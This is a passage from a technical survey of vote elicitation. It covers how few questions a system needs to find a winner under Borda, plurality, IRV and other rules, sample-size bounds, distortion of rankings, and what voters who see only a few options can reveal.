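| 3 with b first | a or c? | a | 1 |
| 1 with c first | a or b? | a | 2 |

The strategy therefore starts with the voter who chose c. If this voter prefers a, then a gets at least 12 points and b at most 13, so minimax regret falls from 3 to 1. One favourable answer from any of the other six voters would then bring it to zero.

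If the voter prefers b, minimax regret stays at 3, and a and b become equally good choices because either could beat the other by 14 points to 11. The next answer reduces minimax regret to 2 whichever option it favours. If it favours b, the group's best choice changes from a to b. Minimax regret reaches zero once three of these later answers favour the same option.

In both cases, six answers are always enough to find a necessary co-winner. If each answer is a coin toss, the strategy needs about 4.0 answers on average, compared with about 4.6 if the system asks the seven voters in random order.

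Lu and Boutilier prove that the strategy never asks a question whose answer is already known, and that it always has a question to ask while minimax regret is above zero. It therefore ends with a necessary co-winner, unless the group stops earlier with a nearly optimal choice. But it does not always use the fewest questions possible, because it evaluates only one question at a time, based on the most favourable answer.

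### Tests on sushi rankings and Irish ballots

Lu and Boutilier tested the strategy under Borda, taking the answers from two datasets of complete rankings. One has 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The other has 3,662 ballots from the Dublin North constituency in Ireland's 2002 election, each ranking all 12 candidates.

They compared the strategy with random questions and with a method that maximizes new information, whether or not it matters for the result. They also tried both comparisons and requests for a voter's next favourite. The table shows the average number of answers per voter needed to reach zero regret.

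| Method | Sushi, comparisons | Irish, comparisons | Sushi, next favourites | Irish, next favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current solution strategy | 11.82 | 18.57 | 3.40 | 5.47 |
| Random questions | 20.63 | 31.22 | 5.50 | 8.38 |
| Most new information | 20.64 | 31.82 | 4.18 | 6.91 |
| Sorting every ranking | 25 | 33 | – | – |

When the questions were comparisons, choosing them to gain the most new information was no better than choosing them at random. Much of what these methods learned was the order of options that could not win. The current-solution strategy needed roughly half as many comparisons as a full sort and took only a few milliseconds to choose each question.

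Groups that accept a nearly optimal choice can stop much sooner. On the Irish ballots, 5.82 comparisons per voter reduced minimax regret to 18% of its starting value, while random questions needed 24.03 to reach the same level. Before any questions, regret is 11 points per voter, so in the worst case the group's choice could still be about 2 points per voter behind the winner. That guarantee is loose, but the choice may already be the best one.

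Lu and Boutilier also simulated groups of 100 voters with 20 options, using the Mallows model, in which rankings cluster around a common reference ranking. Each pair of options that a ranking orders differently from the reference multiplies that ranking's probability by a number φ between 0 and 1. The strategy needs few questions when φ is small and voters largely agree, but it needs nearly complete rankings when φ is 1 and all rankings are equally likely.

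These tests assume that voters always answer and never contradict themselves. The Irish rankings also come from voters who were unusually willing to rank candidates, since only about 8% of the constituency's 43,942 ballots ranked every one. People who would struggle to rank 12 candidates might also struggle to answer 18 comparisons, especially between candidates they know little about.

### Asking everyone in rounds

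*Practical voting rules with partial information* (Kalech et al., 2011) tests two methods that question all voters in rounds. The first asks every voter for one more choice in each round until there is a necessary winner. It reduced communication by 35% on average in tests with simulated and real data. Lu and Boutilier report that the savings were larger when voters had similar preferences.

The second method runs for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, every voter ranks a few of the options with the highest guaranteed scores so far. The method reduces communication by up to 90%, and the options it chose in the experiments came close to winning. However, it may end without a necessary winner, and it gives no bound on how far its choice could be from the best.

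Lu and Boutilier tested a method that sought the most new information from next-favourite queries, essentially Kalech and colleagues' first method. It needed about a quarter more answers than the current solution strategy, which can skip voters whose next choice matters less. For example, suppose a voter has named their two favourites out of ten options. If neither is x or w, learning that x comes next could reduce w's largest possible lead over x by 8 points. If the voter has already named x but not w, the next answer can reduce that lead by only 1 point.

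### Comparing a system with hindsight

Experiments show how a method performs on particular data, but not how badly it could do on other ballots. The competitive ratio measures this by comparing the number of queries the system makes with the fewest it would have needed in hindsight, for the worst possible set of ballots.

In *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, Shah and Yu (2026) calculate this ratio for systems that can only ask a voter for their next favourite. These systems stop when the winner, or every tied winner, is certain.

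For plurality, the best possible ratio is 2, and asking all n voters for their favourite achieves it. This takes n queries, and even someone who knew every answer in advance would need at least n/2 to prove that an option a must win. With fewer, more than half of the voters would not have answered, and if they all put another option first, that option would win.

No other method can guarantee a ratio below 2. Suppose there are 101 voters and, whatever order the system asks them in, the first 50 choose a and the next 49 choose b. The two remaining voters could still make b the winner, so the system has to ask a 100th voter. If that voter chooses a, the result is settled after 100 queries. Asking only the 51 voters who chose a would have been enough, so the ratio is 100/51, or about 1.96. This ratio approaches 2 as the number of voters grows.

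The table shows the best ratio any system can guarantee. Under k-approval, each voter gives one point to each of their top k options.

| Rule | Best guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 |
| k-approval, for k from 2 to m − 1 | k |
| Borda | at least 3 and at most of order √m |
| Any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner | of order m |

The lower bound for Borda comes from near-ties. Suppose 200 voters rank a, b, c and 100 rank b, c, a, so a and b tie at 400 points. Shah and Yu swap the second and third choices on one ballot, which makes a the only winner, and have the system ask for that ballot's second choice last. Until then, a and b could still be tied, so the system needs all 600 first and second choices. If it had known which questions to ask, 202 answers would have been enough. With more voters, the ratio between these two numbers approaches 3.

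To limit the number of queries under Borda, a system could ask for everyone's favourite, then everyone's second choice, and so on, stopping as soon as the winner is certain. But a single voter can make it ask far more queries than it needs. Suppose there are 101 voters and 20 options. Fifty voters rank a first and b second, fifty rank b first and a second, and the last voter ranks a second to last and b last. After two rounds, only a and b can win, and only the last voter's ranking can separate them. The system would still ask every voter for 19 choices, or 1,919 in total, when 219 would be enough if it asked only the last voter after the second round.

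Shah and Yu's LevelPruning algorithm avoids this. After each round, it calculates every option's lowest and highest possible score and discards options that can no longer win. It then stops asking voters who have already named all the remaining options. In this example, it asks only the last voter to continue and needs 219 queries. Its competitive ratio for Borda is at most of order m^(2/3), but on some profiles it is at least of order √m.

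A second algorithm, MultiScaleScore, guarantees a ratio of order √m. It first looks for a winner whose average position is near the top of the rankings, then gradually relaxes this standard:

1. Start with g = 1.
2. Ask every voter for their top 2g options.
3. List the options that could still have an average position of g or better. There are at most 2g − 1 of them.
4. For each of these options, keep asking voters who have not named it until its exact score is known or it can no longer meet the standard.
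5. If any option meets the standard, elect the one with the highest score. Otherwise, double g and repeat from step 2. Once g would exceed √m, ask for full rankings instead.

This works because a winner with a poor average position takes many questions to confirm even with hindsight, so the system has room to ask more questions before it finds one. The language model GPT-5.6-Sol derived this result from an earlier version of the paper, which had only the m^(2/3) bound.

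The proven limit on the ratio is 20√m, where m is the number of options and is at least five. Asking for full rankings already guarantees a ratio of at most m, so the new guarantee is better only when there are more than 400 options, which makes it most relevant to large online consultations. Shah and Yu leave open whether some algorithm can guarantee a fixed ratio for Borda, however many options there are.

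For Condorcet rules, Shah and Yu construct profiles in which w is the Condorcet winner only because two voters rank it above its closest rival, c. Almost half of the voters, including these two, rank both w and c at the bottom. The system can't distinguish the two from the rest of that group until it reaches the end of their rankings. With 1,000 voters and 20 options, it needs at least 9,424 queries to find them, although 613 would have been enough in hindsight.

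Real profiles seem much easier. Shah and Yu tested LevelPruning on complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, using at least 7,000 profiles for each voting rule. The median ratio was typically close to 2 and did not clearly increase with the number of options, even under Copeland's rule and a form of maximin. Compared with asking everyone in every round, pruning helped most under Borda.

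With a ratio of about 2, a better method could make only a limited improvement on a typical profile, at least with this kind of query. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable. Under Copeland's rule, for instance, the shortest proof often needs a few answers from the winner's supporters and none from many of its opponents, but a real system can't identify these voters in advance. We can also infer little about the hardest profiles from a median.

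### What questions reveal to voters

Asking people in turn can give them reasons to vote dishonestly that they would not have if everyone voted at once. Conitzer and Sandholm show this with three voters who use approval voting to choose among a, b and c. The third voter values a at 1, b at 1/4 and c at 0, and an honest voter approves only options worth at least 1/2. If everyone votes at once, the third voter does best by honestly approving only a.

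Now suppose the system asks the first voter and, if they approve only c, asks the second voter next. If the second voter also approves only c, the system can stop. If the third voter is asked last, they can therefore infer that the second voter approved both b and c. At that point c has two approvals, b has one and a has none. Since a can no longer win, the third voter does better by also approving b, which ties b with c. Conitzer and Sandholm designed this order of questions to finish as quickly as possible on average, so the incentive to lie comes from making the questioning efficient.

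Collecting whole ballots one at a time provably creates no new incentives if voters learn only that the system has asked them. This is hard to ensure, because the timing of a question may itself be a clue. A system that asks for parts of a ballot must also base the content of each voter's next question only on that voter's own earlier answers, though other people's answers may affect whether it asks the question at all.

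"What is your next favourite?" meets this condition because the question is always the same, but the comparisons in the current solution strategy do not. A voter asked to choose between two of 20 options, a and b, can guess that these are the main contenders. Restricting the questions makes this harder to guess, but the system may then have to ask more of them.

### Effort, waiting and repeated contact

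On the sushi data, the current solution strategy needed either 3.40 next-favourite answers or 11.82 comparisons per voter. Which takes less mental effort depends on how much harder it is to pick a favourite from ten options than from two. In *Query-Based Committee Selection*, Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2026) propose several formulas for this effort. A simple one counts the options the voter must pick out. A more detailed one multiplies the number of options in the question by the number of groups the voter must sort them into, and lowers the result when the groups are unequal in size.

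| Question | Simple cost | Detailed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two do you prefer? | 1 | 4 |
| Which of these ten is your favourite? | 1 | 16.8 |
| Which five of these ten do you prefer? | 5 | 20 |
| How do you rank all ten? | 9 | 100 |

On the sushi data, next-favourite questions take less than a third of the effort of comparisons under the simple formula, but slightly more under the detailed formula, at about 51 units per voter against 47. Counting queries is therefore not enough to tell which kind of question is easier for voters.

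In simulated committee elections, Zimet and colleagues found that repeatedly asking voters to split a set of options gave the best balance between effort and accuracy. However, their formulas are based on plausible assumptions about effort rather than measurements of it.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, instead estimated the cost of different questions about hotels through experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Their system uses a statistical model of preferences to choose the question with the most expected information per unit of cost. In simulations, this predicted preferences much more accurately than random questions on the same budget. The system estimates each option's probability of winning, but these estimates are only as reliable as the model. Like the current solution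 strategy, it looks just one question ahead, which Zhao and colleagues note can be arbitrarily worse than planning further ahead.

Predictions can also reduce the number of comparisons needed to collect a full ranking. *Preference Elicitation as Average-Case Sorting* (2021) shows that if a voter's ranking of m alternatives follows a known Mallows model, finding it takes an expected number of comparisons of order m instead of m log m. The system can start from the predicted ranking and use the voter's answers to correct it.

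The time spent waiting for replies can matter more than the number of questions voters answer. The current solution strategy needs each answer before it can choose the next question. With 100 voters ranking sushi, it needs an average of 3.40 answers per voter, or 340 questions asked one after another. If each reply takes an hour, the vote lasts about two weeks. Kalech and colleagues' first method needs about 418 answers from the same group, but everyone can reply at the same time, so about five rounds, or five hours, may be enough.

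The strategy may also require questioning the same person several times, and each interruption is a burden even if the question is easy. Lu and Boutilier, in *Vote Elicitation with Probabilistic Preference Models*, describe a three-way trade-off between the quality of the winner, how much information voters provide and the number of rounds. Asking for full rankings determines the winner in one round but takes voters the most effort. A group that can contact its members only once could instead ask for their top few choices and accept a small risk that these will not identify a good enough option.

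## Settling for a probable or nearly best choice

A group may need nearly full rankings from almost everyone to be certain of a Borda winner, so the work grows with the population. A group that accepts a small chance of error can ask a random sample instead. The sample size depends on how accurate the group wants to be, and it doesn't need to be larger for a billion people than for a million.

### How many voters to sample

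An option's normalised Borda score is its average Borda points over all voters, divided by m − 1 so that first place counts 1 and last place counts 0. The group estimates this score by picking N voters at random, getting a full ranking from each, and averaging over just those voters.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an estimate is likely to be from the truth. For one option, the chance of an error of ε or more is less than 2e^(−2Nε²). With m options, the chance that at least one estimate is that far off is at most m times as large, a step known as a union bound. If we set 2m·e^(−2Nε²) equal to δ, the chance of error the group accepts, we get

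N = ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

For 1,000 options, an error of 0.02 and 95% confidence, this is ln(40,000)/0.0008, or about 13,250 voters.

| Options | Voters for an error of 0.02 | Voters for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,490 | 29,960 |
| 1,000 | 13,250 | 52,980 |
| 1,000,000 | 21,880 | 87,520 |

Adding options costs little, because m appears only inside the logarithm, but halving the error takes four times as many voters.

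If every estimate is within 0.02 of the true score, the option that leads in the sample is the true Borda winner whenever the top two true scores are more than 0.04 apart. With 1,000 options, a gap that wide requires voters to rank the winner about 40 places above the runner-up on average. If the gap is smaller, the sample leader may not be the true winner, but its true score is at most 0.04 below the winner's. Both results hold with 95% confidence.

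The group doesn't know the true gap, but it can measure the gap in the sample. If the leader is ahead by more than 0.04 in the sample, the group can be 95% confident that the leader is the true winner. *Query-efficient winner prediction in district-based elections* (2026) describes a similar test, which compares the estimated lead with a threshold to decide whether more queries are necessary. If the group repeats such a test as answers arrive, it has to divide its 5% chance of error among the tests.

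### Sample sizes for other rules

Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, measure how close an election is by its margin of victory, the smallest number of votes that would have to change to produce a different winner. They assume this margin is at least εn and ask how many votes must be sampled at random to identify the winner with probability at least 1 − δ. The table shows sample sizes that are enough, ignoring constant factors.

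| Rule | Voters to sample |
|---|---|
| Plurality, plurality with runoff | log(1/δ)/ε² |
| k-approval | log(k/δ)/ε² |
| Borda, maximin, Bucklin, approval voting | log(m/δ)/ε² |
| Copeland | log³(m/δ)/ε² |
| IRV | m²(m + log(1/δ))/ε² |

No method can avoid the 1/ε² factor. Even with two options, telling a 51–49 split from a 49–51 split takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² votes. For Borda, maximin and Bucklin, the number of votes must also grow with log m.

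IRV needs much less communication than Borda when the group wants certainty, but it has the weakest guarantee here. With 20 options, the bound for IRV is more than a thousand times the bound for Borda. The IRV bound may be far higher than necessary, because Bhattacharyya and Dey's only lower bound for IRV is the one for two options.

All these results need a margin that grows with the population. Bhattacharyya and Dey cite a theorem by Xia that when n votes are drawn independently from the same distribution, the margin of victory is almost always of order n or √n. If it is of order √n, 1/ε² is of order n, so the sample has to be about as large as the population.

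### Comparisons instead of full rankings

Few people would rank 1,000 options, even if only 13,250 people had to. But we can estimate the same Borda scores by asking people to compare just two options at a time. An option gets one Borda point for each option below it on a ballot, so its normalised score is the share of all comparisons with other options that it wins. That share equals the probability that a randomly chosen voter prefers it to a randomly chosen other option.

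About 13,250 such comparisons per option therefore give the same accuracy. Each comparison counts towards two options, so 1,000 options need about 6.6 million comparisons, or about seven each from a million people. A person needs at least 8,530 comparisons to sort 1,000 options, so 13,250 full rankings would take at least 113 million comparisons.

Lee, Goel and colleagues (2014) prove in *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* that, with m ideas, on the order of m·ln(m/δ)/ε² random comparisons are enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an idea with at least 1 − ε times the winner's Borda score. If there are as many participants as ideas, the number of comparisons each person needs to make grows only with the logarithm of m.

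Lee and colleagues also tested the method on a public consultation about Finland's off-road traffic law, in which 308 people ranked ideas on 41 topics. They drew comparisons at random from the 72,003 in these rankings and counted how many they needed to reach a given accuracy. That number grew roughly linearly with the number of ideas. Based on this trend, 1,000 participants considering 100 ideas would each need to make about 19 comparisons for an error of 0.05, or about 8 for an error of 0.1.

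Hoeffding's inequality would require 83 comparisons per person to guarantee an error of at most 0.05 95% of the time, whatever people's preferences are. The Finnish figures are instead averages over simulated draws. The Finnish topics also had at most 15 ideas each, so applying the figures to 100 ideas is a long extrapolation.

Voters can rank a few randomly chosen options at a time. In *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, Bentert and Skowron (2019) compared this with having voters rank the same number of their favorite options. Random sets usually gave better results, except when preferences had very little structure. A couple of hundred voters were usually enough for a reasonably good choice.

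Top-k ballots can do worse because some of their errors don't shrink as more people vote. Suppose everyone ranks option x sixth out of 100, and the other options share the remaining places evenly. Option x is the clear Borda winner, with a normalised score of 0.95 against an average of about 0.5 for the others. But no top-5 ballot includes x, however many people vote. In random comparisons with other options, x wins 95% of the time.

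Bentert and Skowron found that maximin needs larger random sets than Borda. Maximin depends on each option's worst head-to-head contest, and 1,000 options have 499,500 possible contests. Even 6.6 million comparisons would give only about 13 per contest.

### How many favourites to ask for

For groups that can ask only once, Lu and Boutilier show how to pick k for top-k ballots. The group sets a limit on minimax regret and a probability of staying below it, such as 95%. The method then has four steps:

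1. Collect complete profiles from similar past votes, or simulate them with a model.
2. For each k, shorten every ballot in these profiles to its top k options.
3. Calculate the share of profiles in which minimax regret stays within the limit.
4. Choose the smallest k for which this share is high enough, allowing for sampling error.

With 20 options, 1,316 profiles (each a full set of ballots from one group) are enough to estimate all these shares to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the target is a 95% chance of success, the method picks a k that is no larger than that target requires and whose true chance of success is above 85%.

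That probability is reliable only if the profiles resemble the coming vote. A bad model does limited harm, though, because the group can calculate minimax regret from the real ballots and ask voters more questions if the regret is too high.

Even under plurality, voters may need to name several favourites if some options might drop out later. If each option has an independent 50% chance of remaining available, a voter's first choice is unavailable half the time, but all of their top five are unavailable only about 3% of the time. *Efficient vote elicitation under candidate uncertainty* (Boutilier, Filmus and Oren, 2013) gives bounds on k, the smallest sufficient number of top choices per voter, for plurality and Borda when options may drop out. It also gives conditions under which k can be zero because a model of voters' preferences identifies the right winner without any votes.

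### When some people are more likely to answer

All the sampling results above assume that the group picks voters at random and that everyone it picks answers. In Bhattacharyya and Dey's model, for instance, the system can learn the full vote of any voter it chooses. But online polls usually include only people who decide to take part.

Suppose a million people choose between a and b, and people who prefer a are slightly more likely to answer.

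| | Prefer a | Prefer b |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 480,000 | 520,000 |
| Chance of answering | 12% | 10% |
| Expected answers | 57,600 | 52,000 |

The poll gives option a 52.6% of the vote, although only 48% of the population prefer it. With 109,600 answers, Hoeffding's inequality suggests the error is at most 0.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, but the real error is more than ten times that. Collecting more answers in the same way would make the estimate more stable, but it would stay at 52.6%.

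In random samples of only 1,000 people, b would come out ahead about nine times out of ten if everyone answered. Weighting answers by age or region can reduce the bias, but only if the people who answer are similar to those of the same age or region who don't.

Even a properly random sample has this problem when some of the people selected don't reply. If 90% reply, the other 10% could have any preferences, so they could add as much as 0.1 to the error in a normalised score. To keep that extra error below 0.02 without assuming anything about the people who don't reply, the group needs replies from more than 98% of the sample.

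### What rankings leave out

A perfect sample only reproduces the result that everyone's rankings would give. That result may still be poor for the group, because rankings don't show how strongly people feel. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two options and evenly divided voters. Suppose each of 100 voters has a total utility of 1 to divide between the options.

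| Voters | Utility of a | Utility of b |
|---|---|---|
| 50 who prefer a, but only just | about 0.5 each | about 0.5 each |
| 50 who prefer b strongly | 0 | 1 each |
| Total | about 25 | about 75 |

The ballots are tied 50 to 50, so a voting rule may elect a, which has a third of b's total utility. If the rule elects b instead, the same ballots can come from utilities that give b a third of a's total.

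The distortion of a voting rule is the largest ratio, over all possible utilities, between the best option's total utility and that of the option the rule chooses. We can calculate the same ratio for a single set of ballots. For the ten voters, with each voter's utilities again adding up to 1, the worst cases are:

| Option chosen | Utilities that make this choice worst | Best total divided by chosen total |
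|---|---|---|
| a | a's supporters value all options equally, b's value only b, and the c voter values b and c equally | 6.17/1.67 = 3.7 |
| b | b's supporters value all options equally, a's value only a, and the c voter values a and c equally | 6.83/1.33 = 5.1 |
| c | The c voter values all options equally, a's supporters value only a, and b's value a and b equally | 7.33/0.33 = 22 |

Option a is again the safest choice. Borda may need the seven partial ballots to be completed, but completing them would hardly improve the guarantee for a. Its ratio would stay between 3.4 and 3.7 whatever those voters answered, because the worst case depends mostly on how strongly people prefer their favourites.

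With n voters and m options, plurality has a distortion of at most m² if each voter's utilities add up to 1. The winner is the favourite of at least n/m voters, and each of them gives it a utility of at least 1/m, so its total is at least n/m². No option's total can exceed n. For 1,000 options, the bound allows the best option's total to be a million times the winner's. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no deterministic rule can improve on order m², even with everyone's full ranking.

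Under Borda, there is no limit to how far the winner's total utility can fall below that of the best option. Suppose three options are each the favourite of a third of voters, everyone ranks a fourth option, w, second, and the voters divide the last two places evenly. Option w wins, but its total utility is zero if people care only about their favourite. Estimating Borda scores accurately from a sample would still lead to choosing w.

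Choosing partly by lottery reduces distortion. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) shows that the best possible distortion for randomised rules is of order √m, where m is the number of options. For 1,000 options, √m is about 32. This result applies to the average utility over the lottery, so a particular draw can be much worse.

### Asking how much people care

A full ranking of 1,000 options contains about 8,530 bits but doesn't directly show how strongly a voter prefers one option to another. Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, therefore studied how low a group can keep distortion with a given number of bits if it can choose what to ask. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, later worked out the answer up to logarithmic factors. With m options, reaching distortion d takes about m/d bits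 per voter if the system asks everyone the same question, fixed in advance, and about m/d³ if it draws that shared question at random.

With 1,000 options, reaching distortion 10 would thus take about 100 bits with a fixed question and 1 bit with a random one. But these estimates leave out logarithmic factors, which are large. The table includes the logarithmic factors for the best known methods and sets the remaining constants to 1, so its figures are only rough.

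| Distortion d | m/d | Fixed question, with logarithms | m/d³ | Random question, with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,130 | 8 | 7,920 |
| 10 | 100 | 660 | 1 | 990 |
| 20 | 50 | 380 | 0.125 | 120 |

For 1,000 options, the random question has an advantage only if the group accepts a distortion above about 12. The fixed question looks much better than a full ranking throughout, since it takes fewer bits and gives far lower distortion.

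The fixed question asks voters roughly how much they value each of their favourite options. With the random question, voters' software compresses their utilities for all the options into a short summary. The system can add these summaries and use the total to find options with high utility. Voters send few bits, but each voter's utility for every option first has to be estimated as a number, which may be harder than ranking the options.

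Asking different voters different things can reduce the information each voter must give much further. Mandal and colleagues report a result by Caragiannis and Procaccia that about log m bits per voter (10 bits for 1,000 options) can be enough for a distortion that doesn't grow with m, the number of options. For example, each voter could privately pick one option at random, with each option's probability equal to the voter's utility for it. In a large group, an option's share of the votes is then close to its average utility. Mandal and colleagues still consider a common ballot the more natural assumption, because most real votes use one.

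Another approach is to collect rankings and then ask each voter for a few exact utilities. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) shows that, for m options, asking each voter on the order of log² m such questions brings distortion down to a constant. *Every Bit Helps* (Ebadian and Shah, 2025) finds the lowest achievable distortion for any small fixed number of questions. With λ questions per voter, it is of order m^(1/λ) when there are more voters than options. For 1,000 options, ignoring constant factors, that is 1,000 with one question, 32 with two and 10 with three. These results hold even if some voters' utilities add up to much more than others'.

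This approach requires voters to have already ranked everything and to answer accurately. In the Finnish consultation, people's ratings depended on the rating they had just given. Participants gave an idea five stars 16% of the time after giving the previous idea one star, and 39% of the time after giving it five.

### When preferences depend on distance

Much lower distortion is possible if voters and options have positions in some space, such as a map of political views, and each voter's dissatisfaction with an option equals their distance from it. This holds even if nobody knows the positions. Distortion is then the voters' total distance from the chosen option divided by the lowest total for any option. Extreme cases are rarer because distances constrain one another. If two options are close together, for instance, no voter can be near one and far from the other.

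The lowest distortion a deterministic rule can guarantee is 3, and *Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) describes a simple rule, Plurality Veto, that achieves it. Each option starts with one point for every voter who puts it first. Voters then take turns removing a point from their least favorite option that still has points. The last option to run out of points wins.

The ten voters' incomplete rankings are enough to apply this rule. Options a, b and c start with 5, 4 and 1 points. If the voters take turns in the order of the original table, the first removes c's only point. After that, a's supporters remove points from b, and b's supporters remove points from a. Option b runs out of points first, so a wins whatever the missing rankings are.

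Each voter sends only a favourite and a veto, or about 20 bits with 1,000 options. But each voter has to wait for those before them, so a large group would take a very long time. Chen and colleagues' own method is faster. It groups voters by favourite, holds small elections within a tree of these groups, and passes the winners up to the next level. In a related method, from *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (2026), voters name their favourites and then use the results to decide which options to approve.

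| Method, with 1,000 options | Rounds | Distortion at most | Bits per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rankings | 1 | 3 | 8,530 |
| Favourites, then approval | 2 | 4.2 | about 1,010 |
| Tree, rankings of up to 32 options | 3 | 5 | about 245 |
| Tree, rankings of up to 10 options | 4 | 7 | about 75 |
| Tree, comparisons of two options | 11 | 21 | about 20 |
| Plurality Veto, one voter at a time | n + 1 | 3 | about 20 |

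Single comparisons are less effective if voters can't first pick a favourite from the whole list. *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons* proves that with m options and t comparisons per voter, the best possible distortion is of order m/t. One pass through the voters is enough to achieve it.

Chen and colleagues prove that a deterministic method with distortion at most α needs on the order of n/α bits in total, even for two options. Adopting the favourite of one randomly chosen voter removes this dependence on n, since only that voter has to answer, and the expected distortion is at most 3. The best known randomised rule lowers the expected distortion to about 2.14, and no randomised rule can guarantee less than about 2.11. But these figures are averages over the random draw. If 99 people want to meet in one city and one person wants to meet in another, following a random voter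 sends everyone to the city only one of them wanted one time in a hundred.

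## When each person can judge only a few of the options

Random comparisons can find an option with close to the highest Borda score among 1,000, even if each participant reads only a few of them. Under some other rules, no number of participants is enough. Halpern and colleagues study what happens when each person can rank at most t of the m options. In their model, a system can show any set of t options to an unlimited number of people and obtain the exact share of the population that holds each possible ranking of that set. It can repeat this for every such set. Real systems have to estimate these shares from samples, so anything impossible in this model is also impossible for them.

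### Two populations that look the same

Suppose each person can compare only two of the three options a, b and c. Consider two large populations:

| Population | Half the voters | The other half | First places for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a, b, c | c, b, a | 50%, 0%, 50% |
| Second | b, a, c | c, a, b | 0%, 50%, 50% |

In each population, the two halves hold opposite rankings, so people split 50–50 on every pair of options. Pairwise comparisons therefore give the same results in both populations, however many people answer. But nobody in the first population ranks b first, and nobody in the second ranks a first.

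A system could still get both cases right by choosing c, which ties for first in each. To rule this out, we need a third population in which half the voters rank a, c, b and half rank b, c, a, so that c has no first places. Mixing any two of the three populations equally produces a single winner:

| Plurality winner | Rankings, each held by a quarter of voters | First places for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
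| a | a, b, c; c, b, a; a, c, b; b, c, a | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| b | b, a, c; c, a, b; a, c, b; b, c, a | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| c | a, b, c; c, b, a; b, a, c; c, a, b | 25%, 25%, 50% |

Every pair still splits 50–50, so the system has to behave the same way in all three mixtures. Even if it chooses partly by lottery, it picks at least one option at most a third of the time. In the mixture where that option is the winner, the system does no better than a random guess.

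Halpern and colleagues prove the same for any number of options and any t below m. In their construction, a and b are always next to each other, and a coin toss puts each other option above or below them. Option a goes above b if the number of options above the two is even, and below b if it is odd. If a set leaves out a or b, judgments on that set don't include their order. If it leaves out any other option, the number above the two is equally likely to be even or odd, so a and b look tied. But a can come first and b can't, because a goes above b when there are zero options above them, and zero is even. With three options, this construction gives the first population, and swapping a and b gives the second.

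So even with the population's rankings within every set of 999 out of 1,000 options, a system could not guarantee more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the plurality winner. However, the gap between a and b that this construction can hide shrinks as each person sees more options. When people see t options, it can hide a gap of 1/2^(t−1) of all first places, which is half when t is 2 but about 0.2% when t is 10. Other populations might hide larger gaps.

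The problem disappears if preferences are single-peaked and the system knows the order of the options on the line, because comparisons between neighbouring options are then enough to find the plurality winner. For example, a voter prefers 21 degrees to 20 exactly when their favourite is 21 or higher. If 60% of voters prefer 20 to 19 and 35% prefer 21 to 20, then 20 degrees is the favourite of 25%.

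### Why instant-runoff voting fails too

IRV has the same problem, because the system can't determine which option is eliminated first. In a three-option version of Halpern and colleagues' proof, 90% of voters are divided equally among the rankings a > c > b, b > a > c and c > b > a. The other 10% are divided equally between two opposite rankings, as in one of the three populations above.

| Rankings of the other 10% | First places for a, b, c | Drops out first | Final round |
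|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c and c, a, b | 30%, 35%, 35% | a | c beats b by 65% to 35% |
| a, b, c and c, b, a | 35%, 30%, 35% | b | a beats c by 65% to 35% |
| a, c, b and b, c, a | 35%, 35%, 30% | c | b beats a by 65% to 35% |

In all three cases, option a beats c, c beats b, and b beats a, each by 65% to 35%. The winner depends on which option has slightly fewer first places, and pairwise comparisons don't show that. Halpern and colleagues extend this result to any number of options and any t below m, where again no method is guaranteed to do better than a random guess.

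### Which scoring rules remain possible

Borda avoids the problem because an option's score is the sum of its results against each rival. In the first two populations, every option gets an average of one Borda point per voter, so the scores are the same in both. Copeland's rule and maximin also depend only on pairwise results.

For other scoring rules, we can start from how often each option comes first, second and so on in sets of t, which the system can count. If a voter ranks an option jth overall, it comes kth in a set that contains k−1 of the options above it and t−k of those below. There are C(j−1, k−1) × C(m−j, t−k) such sets, where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x.

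With four options shown three at a time, a voter's overall favourite comes first in all three sets that contain it. The second choice comes first only in the set without the favourite. Counting first places therefore gives 3, 1, 0 and 0 points to the voter's first, second, third and fourth choices. Counting second places gives 0, 2, 2 and 0, and counting third places gives 0, 0, 1 and 3. The system can compute a scoring rule if and only if the rule's points are a weighted sum of these lists. This means the gap in points between first and last place must be three times the gap between second and third.

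| Rule | Points | First minus last | Three times (second minus third) | Computable from sets of three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Most first places in sets of three | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 2-approval | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 | no |
| Veto | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

When each person sees only t options, a scoring rule is computable only if its points follow a polynomial of degree at most t − 1 in the position. With two options, the points must lie on a straight line, so Borda is the only computable scoring rule that rewards higher places. With three, the points can also lie on a parabola. Plurality, veto and every form of k-approval require people to see all m options.

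Bentert and Skowron had already shown that rules of this kind work with small random sets. Halpern and colleagues proved that no other scoring rule does, and that for those other rules no method can guarantee a better chance than 1 in m.

A system that shows people small sets of options and counts their favourites also gives points to options that aren't a voter's overall first choice, so it differs from a plurality vote. With 20 options shown five at a time, a voter's overall second choice gets 79% as many points as their first. With 1,000 options shown ten at a time, even their 100th choice gets about 39% as many.

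### How many sets the system has to show

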